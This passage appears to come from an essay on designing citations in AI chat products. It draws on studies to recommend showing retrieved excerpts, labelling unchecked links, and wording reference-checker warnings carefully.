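Better evidence supports showing the passage itself. In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), people judged AI answers faster, and about as accurately, when they saw the retrieved passages instead of a whole PDF. An AI-written explanation also saved time, but it made people rely more on the AI's answer when it was a list or summary. *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (2026) tested citations that opened the steps of a data analysis beside the claim. These citations made incorrect claims seem less accurate. The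 users Warren and colleagues interviewed also preferred excerpts to bare links.

A product should also label the links it hasn't checked. *Do explanations increase the effectiveness of AI-crowd generated fake news warnings?* (2021) describes an earlier experiment on news headlines in which warnings on some false stories made people believe the unlabelled false ones more. People may similarly assume that a link without a warning has passed a check. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) distinguishes cues that point to specific risky content from general reminders that AI makes mistakes. A note beside each link is a specific cue, unlike the usual line at the bottom of a chat window.

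Warnings need the same caution as ticks, because checkers often flag real references. *HALLMARK* recommends that a person review each flagged reference and that the flag never be treated as a verdict. The paper also reports that false alarms affect some authors more than others. "Not found in Crossref" is a better warning than "fake" because it reports the search result without accusing the author of something the software can't establish.
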